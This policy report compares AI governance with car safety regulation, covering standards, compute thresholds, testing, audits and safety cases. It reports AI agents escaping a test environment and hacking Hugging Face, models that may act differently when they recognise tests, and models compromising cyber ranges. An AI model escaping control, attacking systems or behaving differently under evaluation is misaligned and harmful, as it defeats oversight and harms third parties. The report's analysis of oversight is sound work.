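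In 2024, a Chinese standards committee issued technical requirements under which a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. This is a performance standard in the sense that car regulators use the term. But much of it concerns political content, and the first risk on the committee's list is material that violates "core socialist values", so a model could pass easily and still be of great help to a hacker.

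The Interim Measures also exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public in mainland China, so they do little about model weights that somebody downloads in Britain. An American company that complains of unregulated Chinese rivals is largely right outside China, although the Measures do regulate the services those rivals offer to the public there.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and large computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft covers setting up a restricted model overseas but not providing access through websites, apps or APIs. The draft exempts technology that is already public and would give open-source exports a simpler licensing process. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies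 in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

The commerce ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims. If officials used the licences for that purpose, they could ask a developer like Moonshot to show that a model was safe before publishing its weights. No Western government can do that. Moonshot announced its limits on hacking eight days after the draft appeared, and may have meant the announcement for the government as well as the public. But the ministry also said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, and a government competing with the United States has other uses for export licences. The controls could equally lead China to keep its best models to itself, which would leave fewer dangerous weights in circulation and less for foreign researchers to inspect.

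### The Paris Call

An agreement between governments could cover competitors that no single country's mandate reaches. The most recent attempt is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) contains the official text and list of signatories.

| | Signed | Did not sign |
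|---|---|---|
| Governments | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, United Kingdom | Among others, the United States and China |
| Companies | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia | Among others, Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai |

Only three of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute grades are on the list, and no Chinese company is. In terms of the carmaker example, the rule still does not cover most of the serious rivals.

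The signatories addressed several gaps that car law never had to deal with. Developers promised to build ways of shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. They acknowledged the risk from people removing safeguards, but said they wanted to keep the benefits of open-weight development. Governments recognised that their laws need to settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. Hugging Face's signature is useful because so many people get open models through its website.

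But the text sets no deadline, no penalty and no limit on the risk a model may pose. Developers agreed to support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the agreement lacks teeth. A developer learns very little from such a promise about whether its rivals, even those that signed, will stop when it does.

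Members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on CFCs, stopped importing CFCs from non-members, and later stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators, so a country could not expect to gain much trade by refusing to join. Richer members also paid into a fund that helped poorer ones comply. An import ban would do little against model weights, which can be downloaded across borders. The chips that developers need for training are easier to control because they are physical goods from a handful of suppliers. The United States, home of Nvidia, did not sign in Paris, but the Netherlands and Japan did, and both have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment. Both governments already restrict some of these exports to China, though they began doing so under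 American pressure and for reasons that had little to do with AI safety.

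## Rule-making speed and the pace of new models

A mandate that covered every serious AI developer could still fail if the models it was written for were out of use by the time it took effect. The US government took 29 years to get airbags into every new car and light truck, and its rule on automatic emergency braking will not bind carmakers before September 2029. A car design stays on sale for years, so even a slow rule usually fits the cars it applies to. OpenAI released a new leading model about every ten weeks between April and November 2026. AI developers do have the advantage that they can change a hosted model for all its users in a day, while a new car feature takes almost two decades to reach nearly every car on the road.

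### Twenty-nine years to require airbags

On 2 July 1969 the US government proposed to require passive restraints, such as airbags and self-fastening belts, which protect people in a crash without any action on their part. Two years later it issued a standard that would take full effect in the mid-1970s. Until then, carmakers could instead fit a device that kept the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Drivers disliked the device so much that Congress put a stop to it in 1974.

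William Coleman, the transportation secretary, suspended the passive-restraint requirement in December 1976 because he expected public resistance. His successor, Brock Adams, restored it. In October 1981, under President Reagan, NHTSA withdrew it ten months before it was due to take effect, according to Judge Mikva's appeals court opinion on the withdrawal, *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co*.

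NHTSA withdrew the rule because carmakers had changed their plans. It had expected airbags in most new cars, but companies now intended to install automatic belts that owners could detach in nearly all of them, so the rule might save few lives. In June 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that NHTSA had acted arbitrarily, because it had never considered simply requiring airbags. The Court also held that judges should review the withdrawal of a rule as strictly as they review a new one. This standard makes mandates harder to abolish after an election, but it also slows the removal of outdated ones.

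In July 1984, NHTSA issued a new rule requiring passive restraints in 10% of cars for the 1987 model year, 25% for 1988, 40% for 1989 and all cars for 1990, according to its *Effectiveness of Occupant Protection Systems and Their Use* (1999). Companies could still choose between airbags and automatic belts. According to the Department of Justice's brief *Geier v. American Honda*, this was because officials feared that some people would disable airbags they had not wanted, and that the bags might injure children in small cars. Officials also thought they could learn which device worked better only if both were on the road. Congress ended the choice in December 1991. Under the U.S. Code's *Automatic occupant crash protection and seat belt use*, every car made after August 1997 and every light truck made after August 1998 had to have airbags for both front seats.

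Officials spent two of the 29 years writing the first standard. Suspensions, reversals and lawsuits took up another thirteen before the 1984 rule, and it was seven more before Congress required airbags specifically. The last seven or so gave carmakers time to prepare. Some of the delay was useful, since the worry about children turned out to be justified. But people also died for lack of airbags, which NHTSA credits with saving 842 lives in 1997 alone, when many older cars still had none.

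NHTSA can move faster when companies want the change. In November 1995 it asked for comments on the harm airbags were causing, and in March 1997, sixteen months later, it allowed less forceful airbags. That rule relaxed a requirement, so carmakers had little reason to fight it.

### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system uses cameras, radar or lasers to detect an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not. US regulators first tried to spread it through a voluntary agreement, which NHTSA and the insurers' crash-testing institute, the IIHS, negotiated with carmakers. By March 2016, NHTSA said, twenty carmakers had promised to make the system standard on almost all cars and lighter trucks by 1 September 2022, and on heavier pickups and SUVs by September 2025. NHTSA estimated that the agreement would work three years faster than a formal rule, and the IIHS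 expected those three years to prevent 28,000 crashes and 12,000 injuries.

Companies kept the promise, and ten of the twenty reached the target of 95% of their vehicles early. Ford, Honda and Nissan were above 90%, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*. But the target was easy to meet, because a system needed only an "Advanced" rating in the institute's tests (Kelley Blue Book's *Automatic braking nearly standard by 2022*). A car could qualify by slowing by 10 mph in a test that started at 12 or 25 mph. Clarence Ditlow, who ran the Center for Auto Safety, told the Associated Press (2016) that a standard this low would save few lives, if any. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA, thought companies wanted the long lead time to avoid redesigning vehicles sooner than planned (PBS's *Automakers agree to put automatic braking in cars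 by 2022*).

In November 2021, Congress ordered a binding standard for automatic braking, which NHTSA issued in May 2024 as FMVSS No. 127. The standard requires cars to avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles an hour, detect pedestrians by day and night, and brake automatically at up to 90 miles an hour for a vehicle and 45 for a pedestrian (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA expected it to save at least 360 lives a year. Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider, and the agency made only small changes. Their trade association then sued in January 2025, three days before the new Trump administration ordered agencies to review pending rules. The court has put the case on hold.

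On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for most carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. The public has 60 days to comment, and the 2029 date stands until the agency issues a final rule, although the title of its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, suggests the change is final. NHTSA points to early tests of 2025 models, which had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, since 90% of new cars already have some form of the system. That figure is compatible with the test results because most of those systems were built to a much lower standard. Carmakers would have had more than five years to close the gap,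 but NHTSA says the technology improved more slowly than it expected.

The agreement saved more than the three years NHTSA had forecast. Basic automatic braking reached most new cars by about 2022, seven to nine years before the binding rule will apply. The agreement may also have delayed that rule. Consumer groups petitioned for a mandate in January 2016, and NHTSA rejected the petition a year later, citing the progress companies were already making.

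### Car models and AI releases

Carmakers usually redesign a model every five to seven years and make smaller changes in between. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and three successors (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra) by November, or roughly one every ten weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 at the start of September and Fable 5.2 in November. The table converts the time that four car rules took into product generations, assuming six years for a car and ten weeks for an AI model.

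| Rule | From | To full effect | Years | Car generations | AI releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability control | Act of Congress, August 2005 | September 2011 | 6.1 | 1.0 | 32 |
| Emergency braking | Act of Congress, November 2021 | September 2029 | 7.8 | 1.3 | 41 |
| Rear seat-belt reminders | Act of Congress, July 2012 | September 2028 | 16.2 | 2.7 | 84 |
| Airbags | First proposal, July 1969 | September 1998 | 29.2 | 4.9 | 152 |

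An AI release is usually a smaller step than a redesigned car, so the last column overstates the difference. Growth in ability may be a better way to measure the delay. Mozilla estimates that the length of task the best models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If that continues, a rule that took only two years to make would apply to models that could handle tasks about 20 times as long as the models its drafters had studied could handle.

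Rear seat-belt reminders, in the table's third row, caused little controversy, yet Congress gave NHTSA three years to write the rule and the agency took more than twelve. Carmakers then asked for more time and got another year to meet the rear-seat deadline, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Congress ordered 22 rules from NHTSA between 2012 and 2015, and by 2022 the agency had finished six, all of them late, according to Legis1's *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog On Mandated Safety Rules* (2026). The agency's staff fell from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026. A new AI regulator would have to compete for staff with AI companies that pay far more.

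Old car standards also cause trouble. On 3 June 2026 NHTSA published 14 rules that only removed obsolete text. Covington also describes proposals to exempt driverless cars without manual controls from standards that assume a person is driving, such as those on windscreen wipers, gear displays and brake pedals. A bill in Congress would make NHTSA review its standards every four years, a period in which OpenAI would release about 20 models at its recent pace.

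### A threshold that efficient models pass under

The numbers in an AI law, such as California's SB 53, can go out of date. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply to frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders' estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator that relied on them would have thought the law covered more models than it did.

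The cause is more efficient training. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. After t years, a model that once needed 10^26 operations needs

10^26 / 6^t.

That is about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries serious risk above a lower threshold, 10^25. At a sixfold yearly gain, a threshold ten times lower stays useful only about 15 months longer.

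*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, noted that no existing model had reached the computing threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which was also 10^26. By 2026 a threshold of that size still excluded many leading models, because developers no longer needed that much computing to train them.

The practical effect on Anthropic is limited, because a company that has trained one model above the threshold remains a frontier developer under the law, and Anthropic publishes safety reports on its smaller models anyway. However, the law does not require a report for a model below the threshold, even if it is more capable than one above it. A new company that trained only efficient models might never come under the law.

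From January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, though the legislature would have to pass any change. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament. A threshold based on ability would go out of date more slowly, but someone would have to measure that ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

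### Tests overtaken within a year

A performance standard depends on a test, and a test can become too easy for new AI models before an agency finishes writing it into a rule. Britain's AISI measures hacking ability by letting models attack simulated company networks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December AISI reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run without human help. That network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol had never compromised it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168.

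The result needs some qualification because AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Even so, models had gone from never solving the test to solving it on every completed run. NHTSA took seven months to turn its proposal on stability control into a final rule, which was quick for a car standard. If an agency had proposed a limit in April based on AISI's small network and moved just as fast, it would have finished in November, when that network could no longer be used to distinguish the strongest models from one another.

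A legislature can also miss its own deadline. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the duties for high-risk uses were to begin on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amendment took effect that postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the *National Law Review* article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). One reason was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. The delay shows that a law that relies on technical standards has to wait for them, though it is weak evidence about rules for frontier models.

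The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of people. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment took effect. Legislators could act quickly because the ban was narrow and did not require them to decide how much safety was enough.

### How quickly a safety feature reaches users

For cars, the date a rule takes effect matters less than the date most cars on the road comply. Americans buy about 16 million new cars and light trucks a year and have about 290 million on the road, so new vehicles replace about 5.5% of the fleet each year. Once every new car has a feature, it takes about nine years to reach half the fleet and 18 to reach all of it, assuming people scrap only cars that lack it. Airbags spread this way. NHTSA estimates that they saved 2,263 lives from 1987 to 1997, more than a third of them in the final year.

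Suppose a rule takes six years to write and phase in. If it requires a car part that no manufacturer fitted earlier, half the cars on the road will have the part 15 years after work on the rule begins, whereas a required filter on hosted AI models would cover nearly every user after six. An AI regulator could therefore be somewhat slower than ideal and still protect people sooner than NHTSA does, provided the danger the rule addresses is still the one that matters.

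When a developer can update everyone at once, a bad change spreads as quickly as a good one. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it three days later. The quick withdrawal limited the damage, but a rule that let companies change safeguards freely would have to cover such mistakes. Updates also do not reach copies of open-weight models, which people can keep forever, whereas old cars are eventually scrapped.

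### Rules designed for fast-changing products

Legislators can regulate how a company works instead of setting a numerical limit or a specific test. SB 53 does this by requiring large developers to follow a safety framework and review it every year. A company can extend its framework to cover a new danger as soon as it recognises the danger. However, the company can also weaken its framework, so the law doesn't guarantee any level of safety. Inspectors also have to judge the company's conduct, whereas a car inspector would measure a result.

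A law can also refer to a technical standard that another body keeps up to date. In the United States, a federal agency that adopts an outside standard must normally name a particular edition and make another rule to adopt the next one, which limits the flexibility of this approach. The European system lets companies show compliance through standards that private bodies write and revise. This brings in engineers who know the technology, but many of them work for the companies concerned, and legal duties can be delayed while a committee finishes the standards, as the postponed AI duties were.

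Kevin Frazier proposed a version without legal force in *New Technology Requires New Regulatory Ambitions*, a 2023 essay in The Regulatory Review. He wants a non-profit modelled on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) to test AI and publish results that buyers can understand. Such a body could start sooner than a new agency and change its tests at any time, while courts would probably block an ambitious agency's rules. Carmakers redesigned their cars for the insurers' tests, but Frazier relies on buyers to demand safer products, and AI buyers have little reason to do so when the harm would fall on strangers. The idea would be stronger if a law required developers to pass the institute's current tests, although this would give a private body the power to decide who may sell.

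Medical regulators have a more precise solution. Since 2022, American law has let medical device makers submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, the tests each version must pass and the risks the changes might create. If the FDA approves it, the company can release those changes without further approval. For example, a company whose software detects strokes on brain scans could retrain it on scans from more hospitals, as long as each new version caught at least as many strokes on a fixed set of test scans.

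Such a plan works because the software has one intended use, which the plan may not alter. A frontier developer could write a similar plan for changes to a filter that sets a minimum share of attacks to be blocked and a maximum share of harmless requests that may be refused. The developer could hardly write one for its next large model, because nobody can list that model's abilities in advance.

*Certified Safe* suggests setting requirements separately for each model, as aviation authorities do when they certify a new type of aircraft. A developer would need permission before training a large model. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one, and the developer could release the model only after passing. The requirements would therefore never be older than the model. But the regulator would need enough experts to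 negotiate several such lists at once, and developers would find it harder to predict the requirements. *Certified Safe* also concedes that researchers don't yet have reliable experiments for every requirement, and it relies on a computing threshold to decide which models need permission.

The last approach is to start with a voluntary agreement and write it into law later, which is roughly how emergency braking developed. AI frameworks went from voluntary to mandatory faster. Anthropic published its first one in September 2023, several rivals followed, and California made frameworks compulsory from January 2026. The legislature could move quickly because it was requiring the largest companies to do something they already did. The White House agreement could become the basis for a federal law in the same way, once companies have set their minimum internal standards in January 2027.

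In both industries, the first standards reflected what companies were willing to accept. Carmakers agreed to emergency braking that might take 10 miles an hour off a slow collision, but they have resisted a requirement that it prevent a collision at 62. Congress could probably copy the AI companies' own standards into law within a year, but it would still have to raise them later against the companies' opposition. Raising the standard for emergency braking has already taken five years, and carmakers have yet to comply.

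## Checking that AI developers comply

A safety rule changes little if companies can break it without anyone noticing. Car regulators catch violations because they can buy a car, measure what it does and compare the result with a number in the rule. Regulators could check some AI duties in much the same way, but nobody can yet verify that a model is aligned.

### How regulators check a car

In the stability control test, a machine steers the car and the standard sets a numerical limit, so two laboratories should get nearly the same result. NHTSA buys the cars it tests from ordinary dealers, so the maker cannot prepare a special one. One car usually gives a good indication of the rest, because the factory builds them all to the same design.

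If the car fails, NHTSA can order a recall and seek a fine, which can exceed $130 million for a related series of violations. The company can contest the finding, but its own engineers can repeat the measurement, so it has little to gain by disputing a clear failure.

The test covers one manoeuvre on a dry track, so a car that passes may still handle badly elsewhere. The maker also knows the test in advance. This usually helps, because engineers need to know what they are designing for, but Volkswagen used its knowledge of emissions tests to cheat on them.

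### Volkswagen's diesel fraud

From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test. In that test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed sequence of speeds, so the software could use signs such as a steering wheel that stayed still while the wheels turned. It ran the emission controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog.

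Outsiders discovered the fraud by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research non-profit, wanted to show European governments that diesels could be clean, and expected that cars built to meet strict American limits would prove it. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who put portable measuring equipment into three diesel cars in 2013 and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly complied. Both Volkswagens passed when tested in a California state laboratory.

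The engineers published their results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and issued a recall that did not fix them. California's regulators kept testing, and in September 2015, after they and the EPA threatened to withhold approval of the 2016 diesels, the company admitted what it had done. The software was in about 11 million cars worldwide. Volkswagen has paid more than €30 billion in fines, compensation, repairs and buybacks, and two of its employees went to prison in the United States.

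Emissions rules are stricter than car safety rules in that a company needs an EPA certificate before it can sell a car. The EPA had certified these diesels year after year, largely based on Volkswagen's own tests. The engineers in West Virginia succeeded because they could obtain the cars, drive them as customers did and compare the readings with a legal limit. Repeating the laboratory test more often would not have helped. The European Union has since added on-road measurement to its official tests.

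### Five AI duties, from easiest to hardest to check

The table sorts five things a law might require of an AI developer. Existing laws cover the first and parts of some others, but none requires proof of alignment.

| Duty | Evidence | Who can see it | What a breach looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | The document | Anyone | The company publishes nothing, or omits a required topic |
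| Keep a safeguard active | Replies to test requests; the company's settings and logs | Anyone can test a public product, but only the company sees the settings | The filter is off for some users, or blocks less than the company promised |
| Run stated tests | Test code, logs and results | The company, and outsiders to whom it gives access | The company skips a test, tests a different version or hides a bad result |
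| Secure the weights | Access records, staff interviews, attempted break-ins by hired testers | The company and its security contractors | A thief copies the weights, perhaps without leaving a trace |
| Produce an aligned model | Behaviour in tests and in use; partial readings of the model's internal activity | Mostly the company, and the evidence is inconclusive even for it | The model acts against its developer's intentions, possibly long after release |

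A published framework does not show whether the company's staff follow it. SB 53 partly deals with this by forbidding large developers from making materially false statements about their compliance. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, but someone must first find out that the statement was false.

Regulators could check a filter much as NHTSA checks cars, by opening ordinary accounts and sending requests that the filter should block. Suppose that a company has switched its filter off for 2% of accounts, chosen at random. The chance that a regulator with 100 accounts has at least one of them is

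1 − 0.98^100 = 0.87,

and with 200 accounts it is 98%. Companies normally ban people who send dangerous requests, so these testers would need legal protection. Brundage and colleagues recommend such protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith.

Tests that a developer runs on its own models are harder to check because the public usually sees only a summary. Developers describe their tests in a "system card", which they publish with a new model. Brundage and colleagues found that these cards often omit how outside evaluators worked and sometimes omit their names. An inspector with the test code and the right version of the model could rerun the test.

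Security is harder still to check. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. An inspector can hire people to attempt a break-in, but even if they fail, a government's hackers might succeed. Brundage and colleagues know of at least two frontier AI companies that have had research secrets stolen, and think there have probably been many more cases.

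Researchers have no agreed test for alignment with a pass mark. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good results can overstate how well they will behave in use. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that reduced emissions during tests, whereas an AI developer might be as unaware as its regulator that its model behaves differently when tested.

### Where AI is easier to check than a car

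Copies of a model's weights are identical, unlike cars from the same production line, which differ slightly. An inspector can therefore confirm that the model a company sells has the same weights as the one it tested by comparing hashes, short codes calculated from a whole file that change if any part of the file does. This check would not detect changes to the model's instructions, filters or access to tools, which a company can make without changing the weights.

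Developers that host their own models can also record every request and reply. No regulator had a record of Volkswagen's emissions on the road, so the engineers had to drive the cars to measure them. The equivalent evidence for a chatbot may already be on the company's servers, but outsiders cannot collect it themselves, and customers' privacy limits what a company may keep or share.

The ten or so frontier developers train their models in large data centres, so a government could station inspectors at each data centre. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each US nuclear power station, and the SAFE AI Act's on-site evaluators would have a similar role. An inspector can see that a data centre is busy, but needs the company's records to find out which models it is running.

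Most AI tests are also cheap to repeat. A crash test destroys a car, whereas even AISI's hardest hacking test typically cost less than $200 an attempt. A regulator could afford to rerun many tests after every update if it had access to the model.

### OpenAI's agents and the first enforcement actions

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, the website for sharing open models. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents running on experimental models. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had removed protections it builds into its public products, and had missed or ignored signs over several weeks that agents were escaping the test environment. OpenAI says it learned of the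 attack days later, from Hugging Face. No court has yet tested the state's allegations, but by OpenAI's own account, its monitoring failed.

Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the attack serious enough to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. A developer could therefore lose control of agents that then attack another company, and have no duty under that law to report it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

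California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had to use older powers. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). In November he sued OpenAI under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He also accuses the company of stonewalling the state's investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). If he wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests its models, which might influence other developers more than a fine under SB 53 would.

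The New York and Illinois laws also rely on incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so they too will depend on how each state defines a reportable incident. *Trust but Verify* recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen the organisations that evaluate models.

The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can test a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry the most serious risks. The office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers inside AI companies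 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Whistleblowers could be especially useful for checking duties that leave no public evidence, such as securing model weights.

The EU had no early warning of the July attack either. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese news outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff. That could be enough to watch ten frontier developers if the staff had good access, but the law covers many other companies too. No fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models had become public by early December.

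### What outside evaluators can see

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside testing in December 2025. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, sending requests and reading replies. A few, mainly government institutes, saw more, such as a model's written reasoning or internal documents. Testing by the British and American institutes found problems that developers fixed before release, so even limited access was useful. But developers could influence when an assessment took place, what it covered and what evaluators published. They also often updated a model afterwards without inviting the evaluators back.

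Governments' access has improved somewhat since then. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models with their safeguards turned off, which the public cannot do. The EU can now legally demand access, but AISI still cannot. The White House agreement does not settle how much the auditors the companies have promised will see. For most independent evaluators, access still depends on the goodwill of the company they are testing.

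### A proposal for auditing AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Miles Brundage and colleagues, would give private auditors much deeper access under government oversight. Brundage runs an institute that promotes such audits. The auditors would check whether a company's safety claims are true and whether its practices meet relevant standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of weights or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

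The proposal defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. The dates in the table are estimates from January 2026, and those for the two highest levels depend on large investments soon afterwards.

| Level | Length of audit | What auditors would see | What they could rule out | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in protection | Already |
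| 2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs, records of computing use, safety documents and staff interviews | Many honest mistakes | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | The inner workings of every model, all training data and internal messages about safety | Subtle mistakes and some deception | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware inspections and unannounced visits by several independent teams | Deliberate deception by the company | Perhaps late 2027 |

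Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 audits for all frontier developers and, soon, level 2 audits for the leading ones. Auditors at these levels still rely partly on what the company tells them, so they could miss a fraud like Volkswagen's. Level 3 and 4 audits would address fraud, but nobody yet knows how to carry them out.

The proposal requires auditors to examine whole companies, because an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. The July attack came from experimental models in a research environment, so an audit of ChatGPT alone could have found every public safeguard working the day before. Auditors would also need to know how a company uses its computing power, since a large unexplained use could point to an undisclosed model.

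Financial auditors routinely inspect secret records without publishing them, so confidentiality need not prevent an AI audit. But clients pay their auditors, and Enron and the German payments company Wirecard both collapsed after auditors approved false accounts. AI auditors could face a worse conflict of interest, because they would have only about ten possible clients at the frontier, most of them very large. Under the proposal, auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and AI companies, and a public body would oversee them, as one already does for American accounting firms.

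That waiting period would be hard to enforce in such a small field. One person who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify* now works for Anthropic, another for OpenAI and a third for the California office that receives incident reports. Such moves spread expertise, but they also mean that inspectors may have worked with the people they inspect, or may hope to work for them.

US aviation regulators let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes before authorities grounded it in 2019. Formal compliance can also hide a danger that people would prefer not to discuss. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. The paper still favours aviation's rules for software, which require detailed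 records throughout development so that authorities can trace how engineers met each requirement. An auditor of an AI company would need similar records to tell whether the company ran a test before a release decision or wrote a justification afterwards.

### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it, an independent expert reviews it, and a company board or regulator decides whether to accept it. Each safety case covers one system, and in it the developer has to explain why following the company's safety framework, which covers all of its models, makes that system safe.

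Industries such as energy and transport adopted safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that following design rules had not made engineers think about the whole system. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, describe how one might work for an AI model. It would state:

- the objective, for example that the chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in 10 million a year
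- the argument, for example that the model lacks the ability to cause such an event
- the evidence, such as test results and reports from outside experts
- the scope, meaning who may use the model, with which safeguards, and how much it may improve before the developer has to write a new case

The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. This approach suits AI because the developer can change its methods as the technology changes. The developer must also state the assumptions behind its argument, which outsiders can then challenge.

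The example objective is far too demanding to demonstrate by experience, because by the 3/n rule that would take 30 million years of operation without such an event. A developer would therefore have to rely almost entirely on argument, and the argument that a model is unable to cause the harm gets weaker as models improve. A developer could once have argued that its model was too poor a hacker to do much damage. OpenAI could hardly say that of GPT-6.2 Astra after AISI's results, so it would have to show that the safeguards work or that the model will not misuse its abilities, and both are harder to prove than inability.

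Safety cases have critics in other industries too. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can create false confidence, since good ones are hard to write and review. Practitioners mostly consider them effective, but there is little direct evidence that they prevent accidents. A regulator would also need reviewers who know enough to reject a persuasive document from a company that understands its model better than they do.

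### Looking inside a model

Engineers can examine a car's software line by line, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers learned in training, not written by a programmer. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, hope to provide better evidence of alignment than behaviour alone can. If they could read a model's aims from its internal activity, an inspector would not have to infer them from its answers.

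Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities on 3 December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey explains that fully explaining how a model works has proved difficult, so the team will concentrate on safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. The team's more promising methods translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses them as the basis for some of the monitors on its live services. But the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. Anthropic has an incentive to present its research favourably, so this admission deserves considerable weight.

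An auditor could still use such tools to find behaviour worth investigating. A warning might lead to a better test or a search of the logs, but the absence of a warning would prove little. Outsiders would also need access to the model's internal activity, which few have.
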